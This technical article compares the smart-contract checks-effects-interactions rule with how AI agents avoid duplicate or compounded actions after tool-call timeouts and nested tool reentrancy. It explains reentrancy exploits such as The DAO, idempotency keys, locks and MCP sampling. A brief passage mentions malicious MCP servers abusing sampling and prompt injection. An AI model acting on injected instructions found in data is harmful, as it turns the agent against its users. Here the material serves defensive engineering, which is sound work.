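# Checks-Effects-Interactions Ordering for AI Agents That Call External Tools

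## What happens when a contract or an agent calls something outside itself?

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop that chooses tool calls, reads the results and chooses again. A tool call is a request to another program, such as a mail server or a payment service. Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its invoices. The agent sends a $500 payment to a supplier and gets a timeout error instead of a receipt. Giving up leaves the supplier unpaid if the request never arrived, but resending the payment pays the supplier a total of $1,000 if the request arrived and only the receipt was lost.

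After a timeout, the agent can't tell whether the request took effect. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026), a study of how agents recover from this kind of failure, lists three possibilities that look identical to the agent. The service may never have executed the request, it may have executed it but the response was lost, or the request may still be in progress and take effect later (a late commit). An explicit error from the server is hardly more informative. Stripe's *Advanced error handling*, a guide for developers who use the company's payment service, advises treating the outcome of a generic server error as indeterminate because the operation may have gone through anyway.

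Programmers of smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, have a rule called checks-effects-interactions, under which a contract tests its conditions, updates its own state, and only then calls outside code. Does the same order stop an AI agent from repeating or compounding an action when its next decision depends on a tool's reply or the lack of one?

No published study seems to test the rule on agents under the name "checks-effects-interactions". Most of the evidence is about related techniques, such as labels that let a service recognise a repeated request, or logs that a program writes before it acts. How far any of this applies to agents depends on how similar their outside calls are to those of contracts.

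### Calls between contracts

*Introduction to smart contracts*, in the Ethereum blockchain's documentation, defines a smart contract as code and data at a particular address on the chain. The code is a set of functions, and the data is the state that those functions read and change. The usual comparison, from Nick Szabo, is to a vending machine, which dispenses a snack for the right money and button press without a clerk's approval. A payment contract might hold $500 worth of ether, Ethereum's currency, and release it when a supplier asks.

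A contract does nothing until somebody sends a transaction. *Transactions*, another page of the same documentation, describes this as a signed instruction from an account, for example to pay Alice one ether or to run a particular function of a contract. While that function runs, it may make an external call, which means calling a function of another contract or sending it money. Either can set the other contract's code running. *Smart contract security* explains that on Ethereum the calling contract pauses until the call returns. Until then, the other contract's code, which a stranger may have written, is in control. *Security Considerations*, from the documentation of Solidity, a widely used contract language, warns that this code can call back into the first contract before the first call has finished, which makes a reentrancy attack possible.

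When something fails, a contract can also revert. According to Solidity's *Expressions and Control Structures*, a revert undoes all state changes in the current call and in every call made from within it. The failure then normally passes up to the caller and undoes the caller's changes too. If no caller catches it, the transaction changes no balances except through the fee that the sender pays for the computation. The designers reasoned that there is no safe way to continue once an expected effect has failed to occur.

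A caller can catch the failure and carry on, and even then it has reliable information. Solidity runs the branch of code for failures only when the called contract's changes are gone, and the branch for success only when they are still in place. (A few low-level forms of call return the value "false" on failure instead, which a programmer can forget to check.)

This works because the caller and the called contract share one ledger. A contract cannot fetch data from outside the blockchain, so the same undo covers whatever it calls. Once the transaction has gone through, no later failure reverts it, and getting the money back takes a new transaction.

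### The agent loop

An agent has two parts. The model produces text. The harness is the ordinary program around the model that sends it text, executes its tool calls and keeps records. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, takes the reader through the cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. With the $500 payment as the task, the same cycle goes like this:

1. The harness assembles a prompt out of its standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's request to pay the invoice.
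2. The model reads the prompt and produces either a final answer or a proposed tool call. Here it proposes a call: a short piece of structured text with the name of the payment tool, the supplier and the amount. No money has moved yet.
3. The harness executes the call. It sends the request to the payment service and waits for a reply.
4. The harness adds the call and its output to the prompt. In this case the output is the timeout error.
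5. The harness sends the longer prompt back to the model, which chooses again. The loop stops when the model writes a message to the user instead of another call.

The failure thus reaches the model as text, which is what harness builders intend. Strands Agents, a framework for building agents, returns tool errors to the model as results and keeps the loop running so that the model can recover or try something else. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a similar choice in the company's hosted agent service. If the container running the model's code fails, the harness reports a tool-call error to Claude, which may decide to retry. That is sensible for a crashed file search, but when a payment times out, it lets the model decide whether to pay again, even though the model may have been told nothing more than "timed out".

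Repeated requests can also come from outside the model. Stripe's software libraries can automatically retry a failed request before the model receives any result, and a network can deliver a single request twice (redelivery). An agent may therefore pay twice even though it proposed one payment and received one success response.

The agent reaches many tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). A tool's provider runs an MCP server, and the harness sends the model's calls to that server in a standard format.

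Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, have a compact way to state what goes wrong. They write a tool call as a tuple $(a, r, S, S')$, where $a$ is the action, $r$ the response that the agent receives, and $S$ and $S'$ the state of the world before and after. The call is atomic if and only if

$$r \equiv (S \to S'),$$

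that is, if the response faithfully reports what changed. A call between two contracts comes close to this, since the caller learns whether the other side's changes stand. The $500 payment can fail the definition badly: $S'$ contains the payment, and $r$ is a timeout.

Programmers call the change from $S$ to $S'$ a side effect, which here means a change that a tool call makes outside the agent. Paying the supplier and sending an email both have side effects, but looking up the supplier's balance does not. There is generally no revert for an agent's side effects. Even if the harness deletes the failed call from the prompt or restarts the whole task, the supplier still has the $500. Asking for a refund requires another request, which can also time out.

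### Where the record of the payment can live

The first place is the model's context, the text that the model reads at each step. Bolin explains that in Codex every request to the model is stateless, and the harness sends the conversation again each time. If the payment is not in that text, the model has no memory of it. Because the text cannot grow forever, Codex compacts it when it passes a set length, replacing the history with a shorter list of items meant to represent it. Whether the record of the $500 payment survives depends on how well this is done.

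A harness can also keep a durable record of its own. Anthropic's service keeps one called a session, an append-only log of events stored outside both the model's context and the harness process. If the harness crashes, a new one starts, fetches the log and resumes from the last event. Compaction doesn't change the log, so the harness can retrieve an old event and show it to the model again.

The third place is the outside service, whose ledger determines whether the supplier has the money. The agent's side can check it with a read-back, a query about whether an earlier write took effect, but how much this reveals depends on the queries the service offers. Li's test environment imitates common arrangements. Its billing service lists charges with no delay. Search in its mail service lags by 120 seconds, so an agent that checks right after sending an email finds nothing. One of its social platforms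 has no way to list posts.

Before sending a payment request, the agent or its harness can write a line such as "about to pay $500 on this invoice" in the context, the harness's record, or both. Together, these make up the agent's internal record, the closest thing it has to a contract's own state. Neither the agent nor the harness can update the service's ledger in advance, because the only way to change that ledger is to send the request.

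Some state is split between the agent and the service it calls. The July 2026 specification from the Model Context Protocol (2026) project has no protocol-level sessions, and every request carries what the server needs to process it. To keep something across calls, such as a half-finished order, a server issues a handle, which the model passes back as an argument in the next call. The service then stores the order, but the only pointer to it may be in the model's context.

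### Paying once

An operation is idempotent if doing it several times has the same effect as doing it once. Marking an invoice as paid is idempotent, but sending $500 is not, because repeating it sends another $500. Model Context Protocol annotations let a tool's provider describe it as idempotent, read-only or destructive. These labels don't change what the tool does, so repeating a call to a payment tool wrongly labeled idempotent can still send a second payment.

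An idempotency key makes a payment request safe to repeat. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* explains that the client generates a unique key and sends it with the request. Stripe stores the result of the first request with that key and returns it for any later request with the same key, even if the result was an error. So if an agent sends a supplier $500, times out, and retries with the same key, the supplier gets $500 only once. If the second request has a different amount, Stripe rejects it. *API idempotency*, from the payment company Adyen, likewise assures customers that they can resend a payment call after a timeout and the charge will happen only once. Ethereum has something comparable built in. Each transaction carries a sequence number from its sender's account, and the network executes only one transaction per number.

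An agent must use the same key for every attempt at a payment, because the service treats a retry with a new key as a request for a second payment. Stripe therefore tells developers whose retries may span a program restart to generate the key, save it and send it with every attempt. Stripe keeps keys for at least 24 hours and may then delete them, after which a retry with the old key can trigger a new payment. If the agent still doesn't know by then whether the payment went through, Stripe advises developers to stop retrying with any key, look up what happened, and contact support if the records don't show the outcome.

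There are three standard guarantees about execution. At-most-once means that the payment never happens twice but may not happen at all. At-least-once means that it will happen but may happen more than once. Exactly-once means that it takes effect one time. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues borrow the contrast between at-least-once and exactly-once from distributed computing. The table shows what the supplier receives under three policies if the first attempt times out. It assumes that any retry gets through and brings back a reply.

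| Policy | First request lost | First reply lost | Late commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send once, never retry (at-most-once) | $0 | $500 | $500 |
| Retry until a reply comes, no key (at-least-once) | $500 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Retry until a reply comes, same key (exactly-once) | $500 | $500 | $500 |

The first row may not hold if the network delivers the request twice and the request has no key. An agent that sends once and never retries can then still pay $1,000.

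Li proves that the policy in the last row works. Every copy of the request carries the same key, so at most one of them has an effect. The agent keeps sending until it gets an acknowledgement, so at least one does. The proof assumes that the service executes each key at most once, no matter how much time passes. Under Stripe's terms, the proof holds only for the first day, and only if the agent still has the original key and keeps trying.

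Li also counts a duplicate even if it is later reversed. If the agent pays the supplier twice, notices, and gets $500 refunded, the books balance and the task may count as done, but the payment did not happen exactly once.

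## How does reentrancy work in smart contracts, and when does the ordering rule stop it?

The supplier in the invoice example could end up with $1,000 because a reply was lost, but a smart contract can pay twice even when every message arrives. In a reentrancy attack, the recipient's code calls the paying contract again before that contract has recorded the payment, and collects the same money a second time.

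### One share, withdrawn ten times

Solidity's security documentation demonstrates reentrancy with a small contract named Fund. The contract holds ether for a group of people and records each person's share, the amount they may withdraw. Anyone with a share can call the `withdraw` function. The faulty version of this function first sends the caller's share, then sets the share to zero if the payment succeeded. This order looks careful because a failed payment leaves the share intact.

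Suppose the contract holds 100 ether, of which 10 are the attacker's share and 90 belong to other people. The attacker withdraws through her own contract, which calls `withdraw` again whenever it receives ether. The first call reads her share as 10 and sends 10 ether, which triggers a second call. The first call has not yet set her share to zero, so the second call also reads it as 10 and sends another 10 ether, which triggers a third.

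After ten payments the contract is empty. An eleventh call still reads a share of 10, but its payment fails for lack of funds, and the call returns without changing anything. The ten waiting calls then finish, innermost first, and each sets the share to zero. The attacker's entry in the table is now correct, but the attacker has taken the other people's 90 ether.

The corrected version copies the share into a temporary variable, sets the entry in the table to zero, and only then sends the copied amount. If the payment fails, the function reverts. Here is the same attack on both versions, in ether:

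| Call | Faulty: share found | Sent | Left in contract | Corrected: share found | Sent | Left in contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 90 | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 70 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| 4 to 9 | 10 each time | 10 each time | 60 down to 10 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 |

For a share $s$, a contract balance $B$ and $n$ nested calls, the faulty order pays the attacker

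$$s \cdot \min\left(n, \lfloor B/s \rfloor\right),$$

and the corrected order pays $s$, however large $n$ is.

The corrected contract still allows nested calls. Even a payment of zero ether runs the attacker's code, so she can keep calling until the transaction runs out of gas, the unit Ethereum uses to measure and charge for computation. These extra calls earn her no ether and increase her transaction fee.

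The faulty version makes the theft easier by setting the share to zero, which works any number of times. If it subtracted the amount paid instead, the second subtraction would try to take 10 from 0. Current versions of Solidity revert by default when that happens, and the revert would undo the extra payments.

### The DAO

The DAO was an investment fund built as a set of contracts on Ethereum, and its investors voted on where the money went. Fortune (2016) reported that it raised more than $150 million in May 2016 and lost about a third of its value to an attacker the following month. Investors who wanted to leave could split off and move their share of the ether into a new fund, called a "child DAO". On the day of the attack, Ethereum's creator explained in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* (Buterin, 2016) that the attacker was calling the split function from inside itself and collecting ether again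 each time.

The DAO's split function had the same fault as Fund, according to *Analysis of the DAO exploit* (Daian, 2016). It moved the ether to the child DAO, paid the departing investor any reward due, and only then set the investor's balance to zero. The reward payment ran the attacker's code, which called the split function again before the balance was reset.

Someone claiming to be the attacker wrote in an open letter that the amount was 3,641,694 ether and that the extra payments were a feature of the code. Iskander (2026), in *Tridirectional Discriminating-Power Formal Verification of Smart Contract Reentrancy Defense*, estimates that this was worth about $60 million at that day's price. The transactions had gone through, so they could no longer be reverted. But the child DAO's rules kept the attacker from withdrawing the ether for about 27 days, and in July the Ethereum community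 changed the ledger to return it. Some users rejected the change and kept running the original blockchain, so there have been two Ethereum blockchains ever since.

A week before the attack, Christian Reitwiessner, who worked on Solidity, published the fix in a blog post also titled *Smart contract security*. The post included a refund function that set the amount owed to zero before paying it.

### Why the order works

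Checks-effects-interactions divides a function into three stages. The function first tests its conditions, such as who is calling and whether they have enough money. It then makes every change to the contract's own state. Calls to other contracts, including payments, come last. Solidity's documentation recommends this order even for calls to contracts the programmer knows, because a known contract may call an unknown one.

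With this order, a nested call is no different from a later one, as Britten, Sjöberg and Reeves explain in *Using Coq to Enforce the Checks-Effects-Interactions Pattern in DeepSEA Smart Contracts* (2021). Write $\sigma$ for Fund's state before the attacker's withdrawal and $\sigma'$ for the state in which her share is zero. In the corrected contract, a nested call starts from $\sigma'$, and so does a call that she makes the next day. In the faulty contract, the next day's call starts from $\sigma'$ but a nested call starts from $\sigma$, and that gap is what she exploits. Once it has closed, an attacker who gains nothing by calling twice in a row also gains nothing by calling from inside her first call. (The argument leaves gas aside, since a nested call has less of it to spend.)

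The order tends to feel backwards to programmers from other fields. *Checks Effects Interactions*, a page in a collection called Solidity Patterns, contrasts it with the usual good practice of waiting for a call to succeed before recording anything that depends on it. The page calls the blockchain method "optimistic accounting" because the contract records a payment as complete before making it. According to the page, this is safe because a failed payment can revert the whole transaction, including the early record.

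In Fund, such a revert restores the attacker's share of 10. While the payment was in progress, the recipient's code may have called other functions and contracts, which would have read the share as zero. Those calls happened inside the failed payment, so the revert undoes their changes too, and nobody keeps anything they obtained because of the false entry.

A contract can also restore the entry by hand. Reitwiessner's refund function writes the old amount back if the payment fails, and then carries on. He preferred this to a revert, which in 2016 used up all the gas available to the call. Reverting can also let the recipient block the transaction. His example is an auction contract that refunds the highest bidder as soon as somebody bids more. If a failed refund reverts the new bid, the highest bidder can refuse her refund and nobody can ever outbid her. His contract therefore only records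 the refund she is due, and she collects it through a separate function. Writing the amount back is safe because a reported failure guarantees that the payment did not go through and the ether is still in the contract's account.

On a blockchain called the Internet Computer, contracts call each other asynchronously, and an update takes hold before the outside call has even begun. BeamFi's *Checks-Effects-Interactions-Rollback Pattern*, from a developer of contracts there, therefore adds a fourth step to the rule, in which the contract's own code restores the old state if the interaction fails. Between the update and the rollback, other callers can see the new entry and act on it, and restoring the entry does not undo what they did. (An agent's outward actions generally have no revert at all.)

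The rule needs three more things, which Ethereum supplies. The first is state that no call can bypass. Setting the share to zero protects the ether only because every withdrawal has to read the share. If Fund had another function that paid people according to an old list of deposits, setting the share to zero would not stop those payments.

The code must also be deterministic, meaning it always does the same thing given the same state and input. Ethereum contracts meet this requirement. When `withdraw` reads a share of zero, it sends zero ether, however the caller words the request.

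Finally, the ordering rule relies on only one call running at a time. The corrected function reads the share on one line and sets it to zero on the next. If two calls could run side by side, both might read 10 before either wrote zero, and the attacker would get 20 ether despite the correct order. Ethereum's virtual machine, the environment in which contracts run, does not allow concurrency. A nested call can begin only when the first call hands over control, and the rule puts that point after the update.

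### Coming back through another function

The attacker's code can also call a different function from the one that is paying her. Suppose Fund also has a `transfer` function that lets people assign their share to somebody else. The attacker calls the faulty `withdraw` and receives 10 ether. Her code then calls `transfer` and assigns her share, still 10, to an accomplice. When `withdraw` resumes, it sets her share to zero, which it already is. The accomplice then withdraws another 10 ether, so the two of them have 20.

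This is cross-function reentrancy, one of four kinds that Joshi and Golab (2026) describe in *Decoupling Reentrancy Protection from Smart Contract Implementation Logic*. The withdrawal that calls itself is single-function reentrancy. In a demonstration in Ackee's *What is a cross function reentrancy attack?*, an attacker with 1 ether used cross-function reentrancy to take all 5 ether in a vault.

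The ordering rule stops the attack in the case of `withdraw` and `transfer`. If `withdraw` sets the share to zero before paying, `transfer` has nothing to assign. This supports Ackee, a blockchain security company that recommends the rule as the simplest prevention. Iskander, however, writes that the attack works even when the function first called follows the rule internally.

Iskander's warning holds when another function still has an update to make, as happened with The DAO. Its programmers had prepared a new version, 1.1, in which the reward function recorded each reward before paying it. However, the split function still called the reward function before setting the investor's balance to zero. The reward in a nested call was now zero ether, but sending zero ether still ran the recipient's code, which could call the split function again while the old balance was in place. An attacker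 could therefore have emptied the new version too, even though its reward function followed the rule.

The rule therefore has to cover the whole operation, including any function called along the way. Solidity's definition already does this, since it applies to all paths through a contract and puts outside calls after all planned state changes. If every function that shares state follows this rule, a nested call to any of them reads the fully updated state. Britten and colleagues' argument then holds for `transfer` as well as `withdraw`.

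Sometimes the shared state is spread over more than one contract. Suppose Fund records its shares as tokens in a separate token contract and sets the caller's holding there to zero after each payment. During a payment, the attacker's code can call the token contract directly and send her 10 tokens to an accomplice, who redeems them later. This can happen even if Fund's own variables are correct throughout. To prevent this cross-contract reentrancy, Fund has to cancel the tokens before it pays. Cancelling them requires a call to another contract, so the programmer has to classify a step as an effect or an interaction by whether it can hand control to untrusted code, not by whether it stays inside Fund.

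In read-only reentrancy, the attacker's code exploits a value that is briefly wrong. Say an investment pool holds 100 ether and has issued 100 tokens, so each token is worth 1 ether. The attacker redeems 50 of her 60 tokens. The pool cancels those 50, sends her 50 ether, and then lowers its recorded holdings from 100 ether to 50. During the payment, the pool's price function divides 100 ether by 50 tokens and returns 2. Before the payment finishes, her code borrows from a separate lending contract, which looks up the price and accepts her last 10 tokens as collateral at twice their value.

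The lending service Sentiment lost $1 million in this way in 2023. *Temporarily Restricting Solidity Smart Contract Interactions* (Callens, Meghji and Gorzny, 2024) reconstructs the attack. The attacker borrowed a large sum and deposited it in a pool on another service, Balancer, raising the number of pool tokens from about 8,600 to about 139,000. The attacker then redeemed nearly all of the new tokens. Balancer cancelled them and sent the money before updating its records, so the records briefly showed the pool's full holdings against only about 8,600 tokens, which overstated each token's value roughly sixteenfold. The attacker's code called Sentiment's borrowing function four times before Balancer updated its records.

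If Balancer had finished updating its records before paying, the price would have been right. Sentiment, which bore the loss, could have followed the ordering rule in every one of its own functions and still have lent against a false price.

### Locks

Programmers also use reentrancy guards, which are locks that a function checks when it starts. The most common one comes from OpenZeppelin, a provider of ready-made contract code, and stores a single number. As Iskander describes it, the number is typically 1 when no protected function is running and 2 when one is. A protected function reverts if it finds a 2. Otherwise it writes a 2, does its work, and then writes a 1.

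With this lock, even the faulty version of Fund pays the attacker only once. Her first call closes the lock and sends 10 ether, and her nested call reverts because the lock is closed. Consensys Diligence, a security company, gives an example in which the deposit and withdrawal functions share a lock, which protects the withdrawal function even though it pays before it records the payment.

With a lock, the programmer doesn't have to work out which functions depend on the same state. While any function that uses the lock is running, the lock blocks calls to all functions that use it, so an attacker cannot call `transfer` during `withdraw` either. Callens and colleagues show how several contracts can share one lock, and how one contract can have separate locks for groups of functions that need to call each other.

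But a lock protects only the functions that use it. Orion Protocol lost $3 million in 2023 because its programmers had left the lock off a deposit function. An attacker deposited a token whose malicious code re-entered Orion during the transfer and made the deposit appear larger than it was. In the same year Curve, a cryptocurrency exchange, lost $73.5 million from contracts that did have a lock. The programmers had written them in Vyper, another contract language, and a bug in the Vyper compiler had made the lock ineffective.

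Locks often fail against read-only reentrancy. *SmartReco* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the function that pays the attacker and the function she then exploits in another application both have locks. Neither lock stops her, because she enters each function only once, and the price function between them has no lock, since it changes nothing. The paper's detection tool, also called SmartReco, found 43 previously unreported weaknesses of this kind in 123 popular blockchain applications, with about $520,000 at stake. Developers can make a price function check the lock too, but Callens and colleagues point out that this makes an otherwise cheap function more expensive to call.

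Another defence is to limit the gas available to the recipient's code. Solidity's `send` and `transfer` commands send ether with only 2,300 units of gas, too little for the recipient to withdraw again. The command in the faulty version of Fund passes on nearly all the remaining gas. Callens and colleagues consider this defence less dependable than the others, because the amount of gas an operation uses can change over time and differs between blockchains.

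Auditors tend to want both the ordering rule and a reentrancy guard. *Checks-effects-interactions pattern*, from the security company Zellic's audit of the product Aori, covers several functions that updated an order's status after calling outside code. All but one had a guard, but Zellic still recommended moving the updates ahead of the calls.

### Enforcing the rule by machine

Britten and colleagues built a system that proves whether a function follows the ordering rule. They used Coq, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, and DeepSEA, a contract language designed for such proofs. As the system goes through a function, it tracks whether outside code could already have run. This becomes possible once the function has sent ether, and from then on the function may not write to the contract's state. In one example, a function passes the test because it sets a variable named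 `transferSuccessful` to true before making the transfer, but it fails if those two lines are swapped.

The system is stricter than Solidity's documentation because it allows only one outside call per function. If a function made two, the first might fail, and it is practically impossible to predict whether an arbitrary outside call will fail. The system would therefore reject a function that pays ten suppliers in a loop. It also rejects some safe functions, including any that rely on a lock and some whose safety depends on how several "if" conditions combine. In return, the proofs run automatically, and programmers can reuse them in other proofs about the same contract. Britten and colleagues argue informally, but do not prove, that treating nested calls as successive ones is equivalent to a full model of reentrancy.

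The OpenZeppelin lock has a machine-checked proof as well. Iskander proved thirteen theorems in Lean, a proof-checking language like Coq. Six show that the attack on The DAO follows from the logic of its code. Three show that a withdrawal function of Compound, a large lending service, implements the lock correctly.

Another three theorems are about the ordering rule, as applied to Aave, also a lending service. Aave offers flash loans, which borrowers must repay within the same transaction, and its flash loan function follows checks-effects-interactions. Iskander made a copy of the function with one structural change that matters for security, and proved that the original has the safety property and the copy does not. The last theorem combines the results. All thirteen theorems are about a model of the contracts, and Iskander explicitly assumes that the model matches Solidity's behavior.

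Joshi and Golab's system, Sentinel, moves the lock out of the contract's own code and into a proxy. Nobody can edit a contract once it is on the blockchain, so developers often put a proxy in front of it. The proxy is a second contract that receives all calls and forwards them to a version the developers can replace. With Sentinel, every call passes the lock before it reaches the contract, and the lock stays in place when the developers replace the code behind it.

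Sentinel has two modes. The cheaper one protects a single contract, and the other guards against cross-contract attacks by keeping the locks in an external registry that several contracts share. Read-only functions remain available in normal use, but the proxy checks for read-only attacks before it lets a call through. On 70 contracts with known weaknesses, Sentinel's success rate was 40% higher than that of existing methods.

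### Losses since The DAO

Iskander counts more than $500 million in documented losses from reentrancy since 2016. Callens and colleagues list sixteen attacks from 2023 that limits on repeated calls could have prevented, with combined losses of over $136 million. Blocking reentrant calls would have been enough to stop eleven of these, which account for about $101 million of the losses. Most of that $101 million was from Curve, which had a lock that should have blocked the reentrant calls.

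OWASP's *SC08:2026 Reentrancy Attacks* (2026) ranks reentrancy eighth among the ten main weaknesses of smart contracts. OWASP is a non-profit best known for a similar list for web applications. According to Zealynx's *OWASP Smart Contract Top 10*, the 2026 ranking is based on 122 incidents from 2025, with losses of about $905 million, and accounts for how often each weakness was exploited and how much money was lost.

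OWASP's example from 2025 is GMX, a cryptocurrency exchange that lost $42 million that July. One of its functions let the caller name a contract as the recipient of a refund. The attacker named a contract that re-entered GMX when it received control and distorted the average prices GMX used to value its pool. GMX's code updated its state after the outside call and had no lock to prevent the re-entry. GMX's developers had introduced the fault in 2022, in a patch that nobody audited.

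## What in an LLM agent corresponds to reentrancy?

For AI agents, "reentrancy" has no settled meaning. An agent can repeat an action for many reasons, and only some of them resemble the theft from Fund. That theft has four features, which can serve as a test:

1. Control passes outside. Fund sends ether, and the recipient's code starts running.
2. The outside party can cause a new call. The attacker's code calls `withdraw` again.
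3. The first operation is unfinished. The first withdrawal is still waiting for its payment to return.
4. The second operation relies on stale state. It reads a share of 10 ether that Fund has already paid out.

The ordering rule removes only stale state, so it can help an agent only when a repeated action depends on that state and some part of the system reads it before acting again.

A basic agent loop has no nested calls. A tool can return text that leads the model to repeat the call, but by then the tool has finished. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) compares three agent set-ups, one from the MCPBench benchmark and two built on frameworks from OpenAI and LangChain. In all three, the model decides in the next round of the loop whether to retry a failed call.

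The same three set-ups can also run several tool calls in parallel. If the model proposes paying the same invoice twice in one round, both calls may read its status as unpaid and each send $500. This is concurrency, which Ethereum rules out. Unlike in reentrancy, neither call causes the other.

### Tools that call the model

Nesting becomes possible when a tool's own code calls a model. Tian Pan's April 2026 blog post *Tool Reentrancy Is the Bug Class Your Function-Calling Layer Doesn't Know Exists* proposes the name "tool reentrancy" for one result. In Pan's example, tool A calls the model, which calls tool B. B's code calls the model again to format its output, and the model calls tool A, whose first call is still running. The agent made 25 tool calls to answer a simple question and then crashed. Its log listed the nested calls one after another, so the agent appeared to have called the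 same few tools in a muddled order.

Pan distinguishes this from ordinary recursion, in which an agent splits a task and gives the parts to child agents. Those calls are also nested, but they form a finite tree. Reentrancy is about whether a tool can safely start again before its earlier call has finished. This is safe for a tool that summarises text, unsafe for one that begins a database transaction, and safe for one that reads a file unless an unfinished call is still writing to that file. According to Pan, agent frameworks provide no way to declare when a tool can safely be re-entered, and they usually dispatch a nested call as if it were the first.

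Tool reentrancy has the first three features of the contract attack: control passes to the model, the model's output can cause a new call, and the first call is unfinished. Whether the second call relies on stale state depends on the tool. Formatting text twice, for example, wastes only computing time. The harm Pan stresses most is that requests can end with the right answer but cost three or four times what developers predicted. The post explains how the fault can arise but contains no measurements of how often it does.

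The invoice example can be adapted to include stale state. Suppose the payment tool checks that an invoice is unpaid, sends $500, asks a model to write a note to the supplier, and then marks the invoice as paid. If the model writing the note can use the payment tool and calls it, the second call finds the invoice unpaid and sends another $500. Marking the invoice as paid before sending the money prevents this, as in Fund, because the nested call finds the new entry and stops. (If the payment then fails, nothing reverts the mark automatically.)

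This protection comes from the tool's code, which reads the entry every time. If the only record of the payment were a line in the agent's conversation, the model writing the note might not receive that line, and could ignore it even if it did.

### Call graphs and depth limits

Pan's remedies would let the harness detect nested calls and refuse them. The main one is a call graph, a record of which call started which. Before executing a new call, the harness searches the chain of calls that led to it for the same tool with the same arguments. If it finds a match, it can allow the call, issue a warning, or return an error indicating that the tool is already running. Pan expects the model to read such an error and change its plan, which it can't do once it has run out of turns.

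Each tool would also have a label showing whether it is safe to re-enter. Pan recommends "non-reentrant" as the default because a wrong label then causes a visible error instead of silently corrupting data.

These remedies resemble the locks that contract programmers use and share some of their gaps. As in cross-function reentrancy, if a nested call pays the invoice through a second payment tool, the search for the same tool and arguments finds nothing. Changing one argument, such as the message to the supplier, can also defeat a simple comparison. Pan acknowledges that some cycles return to the same situation with different tools and arguments, and that detecting them takes a more elaborate method.

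Like OpenZeppelin's lock, the call graph has to follow the ordering rule. The harness must record a call in the graph before executing it, or the graph would not yet contain that call when it leads to a nested one.

Another proposal is to limit depth, the number of calls that can be open inside one another. Most frameworks limit only the number of rounds. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* compares three set-ups, with limits of 40 rounds, 40 turns and 25 steps. A tool that calls a model five times inside its own code may use only one turn of the main loop. Pan would set the two limits separately, so one agent might have thirty turns and a depth of three, and another three turns and a depth of ten.

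A depth limit caps the damage without correcting the fault. If the payment tool still marks invoices as paid too late, and the harness allows three nested payment calls, the supplier can receive $1,500. Raising a limit after a crash can also hide the problem and let the cycle run longer before anything stops it. Pan describes teams that do this when LangGraph, LangChain's framework for agent workflows, stops an agent at its default limit of 25 steps.

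### Sampling in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol has a feature called sampling that lets a tool call the agent's model. A payment server without its own model can use it to ask the client, the agent's side of the connection, to have its model write the note to the supplier. *Sampling*, a page of the protocol's specification, describes these model calls as "nested" inside other server features.

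The server can offer the model tools to use while it answers. The server then executes the calls the model chooses and sends the results back in another sampling request, repeating this as often as necessary. The specification recommends but does not require that a person be able to deny any sampling request and that both sides limit the number of repetitions.

Until July 2026, the server could send its request in the middle of a tool call, which stayed open while the client responded (Körbächer, 2026, *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests*). A proposal that the project adopted, *Require Server requests to be associated with Client requests*, made this nesting compulsory by banning sampling requests that did not belong to a client's call. The proposal also warned that the wait for a person's approval could be unlimited, and that network equipment might cut the connection first.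 The agent would then face the same uncertainty as after a timeout, while its payment tool was still partway through.

This older form of sampling thus hands over control and lets the server trigger a new model call before the first operation finishes. *When MCP Servers Attack* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2025) lists sampling abuse among the attacks that a malicious server can build into a tool's logic. But a nested model call does not automatically give the model access to the tool that is running. The tools in a sampling request apply only to that request, and the server executes them. The model can therefore re-enter the payment tool through a nested call only if the server includes that tool in the sampling request.

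The model's context is a poor place to keep a record meant to prevent a duplicate payment. The server supplies the messages for the nested call, and by default the client adds no context from the servers it is connected to. The nested call may therefore lack the main conversation's record that the agent has paid the invoice. An entry that the server checks before paying would work regardless of what the model's context contained.

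The current specification, from July 2026, no longer holds the call open. Under the procedure in Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026), a payment that needs a note would go as follows:

1. The client calls the payment tool.
2. The server ends that call with the result "input_required" and asks for the text of a note.
3. The client gets the text from its model.
4. The client sends the original call again with the text attached and a new request number.

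The specification treats the two calls as completely independent. A server that tries to use the old method on a new connection gets an error because no channel exists for such a request, according to the Model Context Protocol project's documentation for its Python library.

No call is now waiting inside another, but the operation may still be half done. If the server sends the $500 before asking for the note, it needs a record of that payment when the second call arrives. It can put its progress in a string called `requestState`, which the client must return unchanged with the second call, so the server doesn't have to store it.

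A client could also return the same string twice. If the string records a person's approval of a payment, and the server pays whenever it receives the string, sending it again could produce a second payment. The specification recommends that servers tie the string to one user and one request, and give it a short expiry time. It warns that these measures don't guarantee single use, so a server that needs this guarantee must enforce it. In the payment example, the server would have to keep a record of used approvals and check it before paying. Under the ordering rule, the server would mark the approval as used before sending the money, though the specification leaves the timing to the server.

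The project has also deprecated sampling. The feature will work for at least twelve months from July 2026, but new software should not adopt it. Van Gent (2026), in *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging*, argued that few clients supported sampling and that approvals and tool loops made it complex to build. Sampling also exposed clients to data theft and prompt injection, in which a model treats text in its data as an instruction.

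As a replacement, Van Gent suggests that servers call a model provider directly. A tool can still call a model while it is running, then, but without notifying the client. The user has no sampling request to approve, and a call graph kept by the client's harness would not include the nested model call. Whoever wrote the server is responsible for preventing re-entry inside such a tool.

### Loops in which every call finishes

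Agents can also repeat themselves without nesting, when the result of one call prompts the next. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies "infinite agentic loops", paths through an agent's code that can keep triggering model calls, tool calls or handovers between agents with no effective limit.

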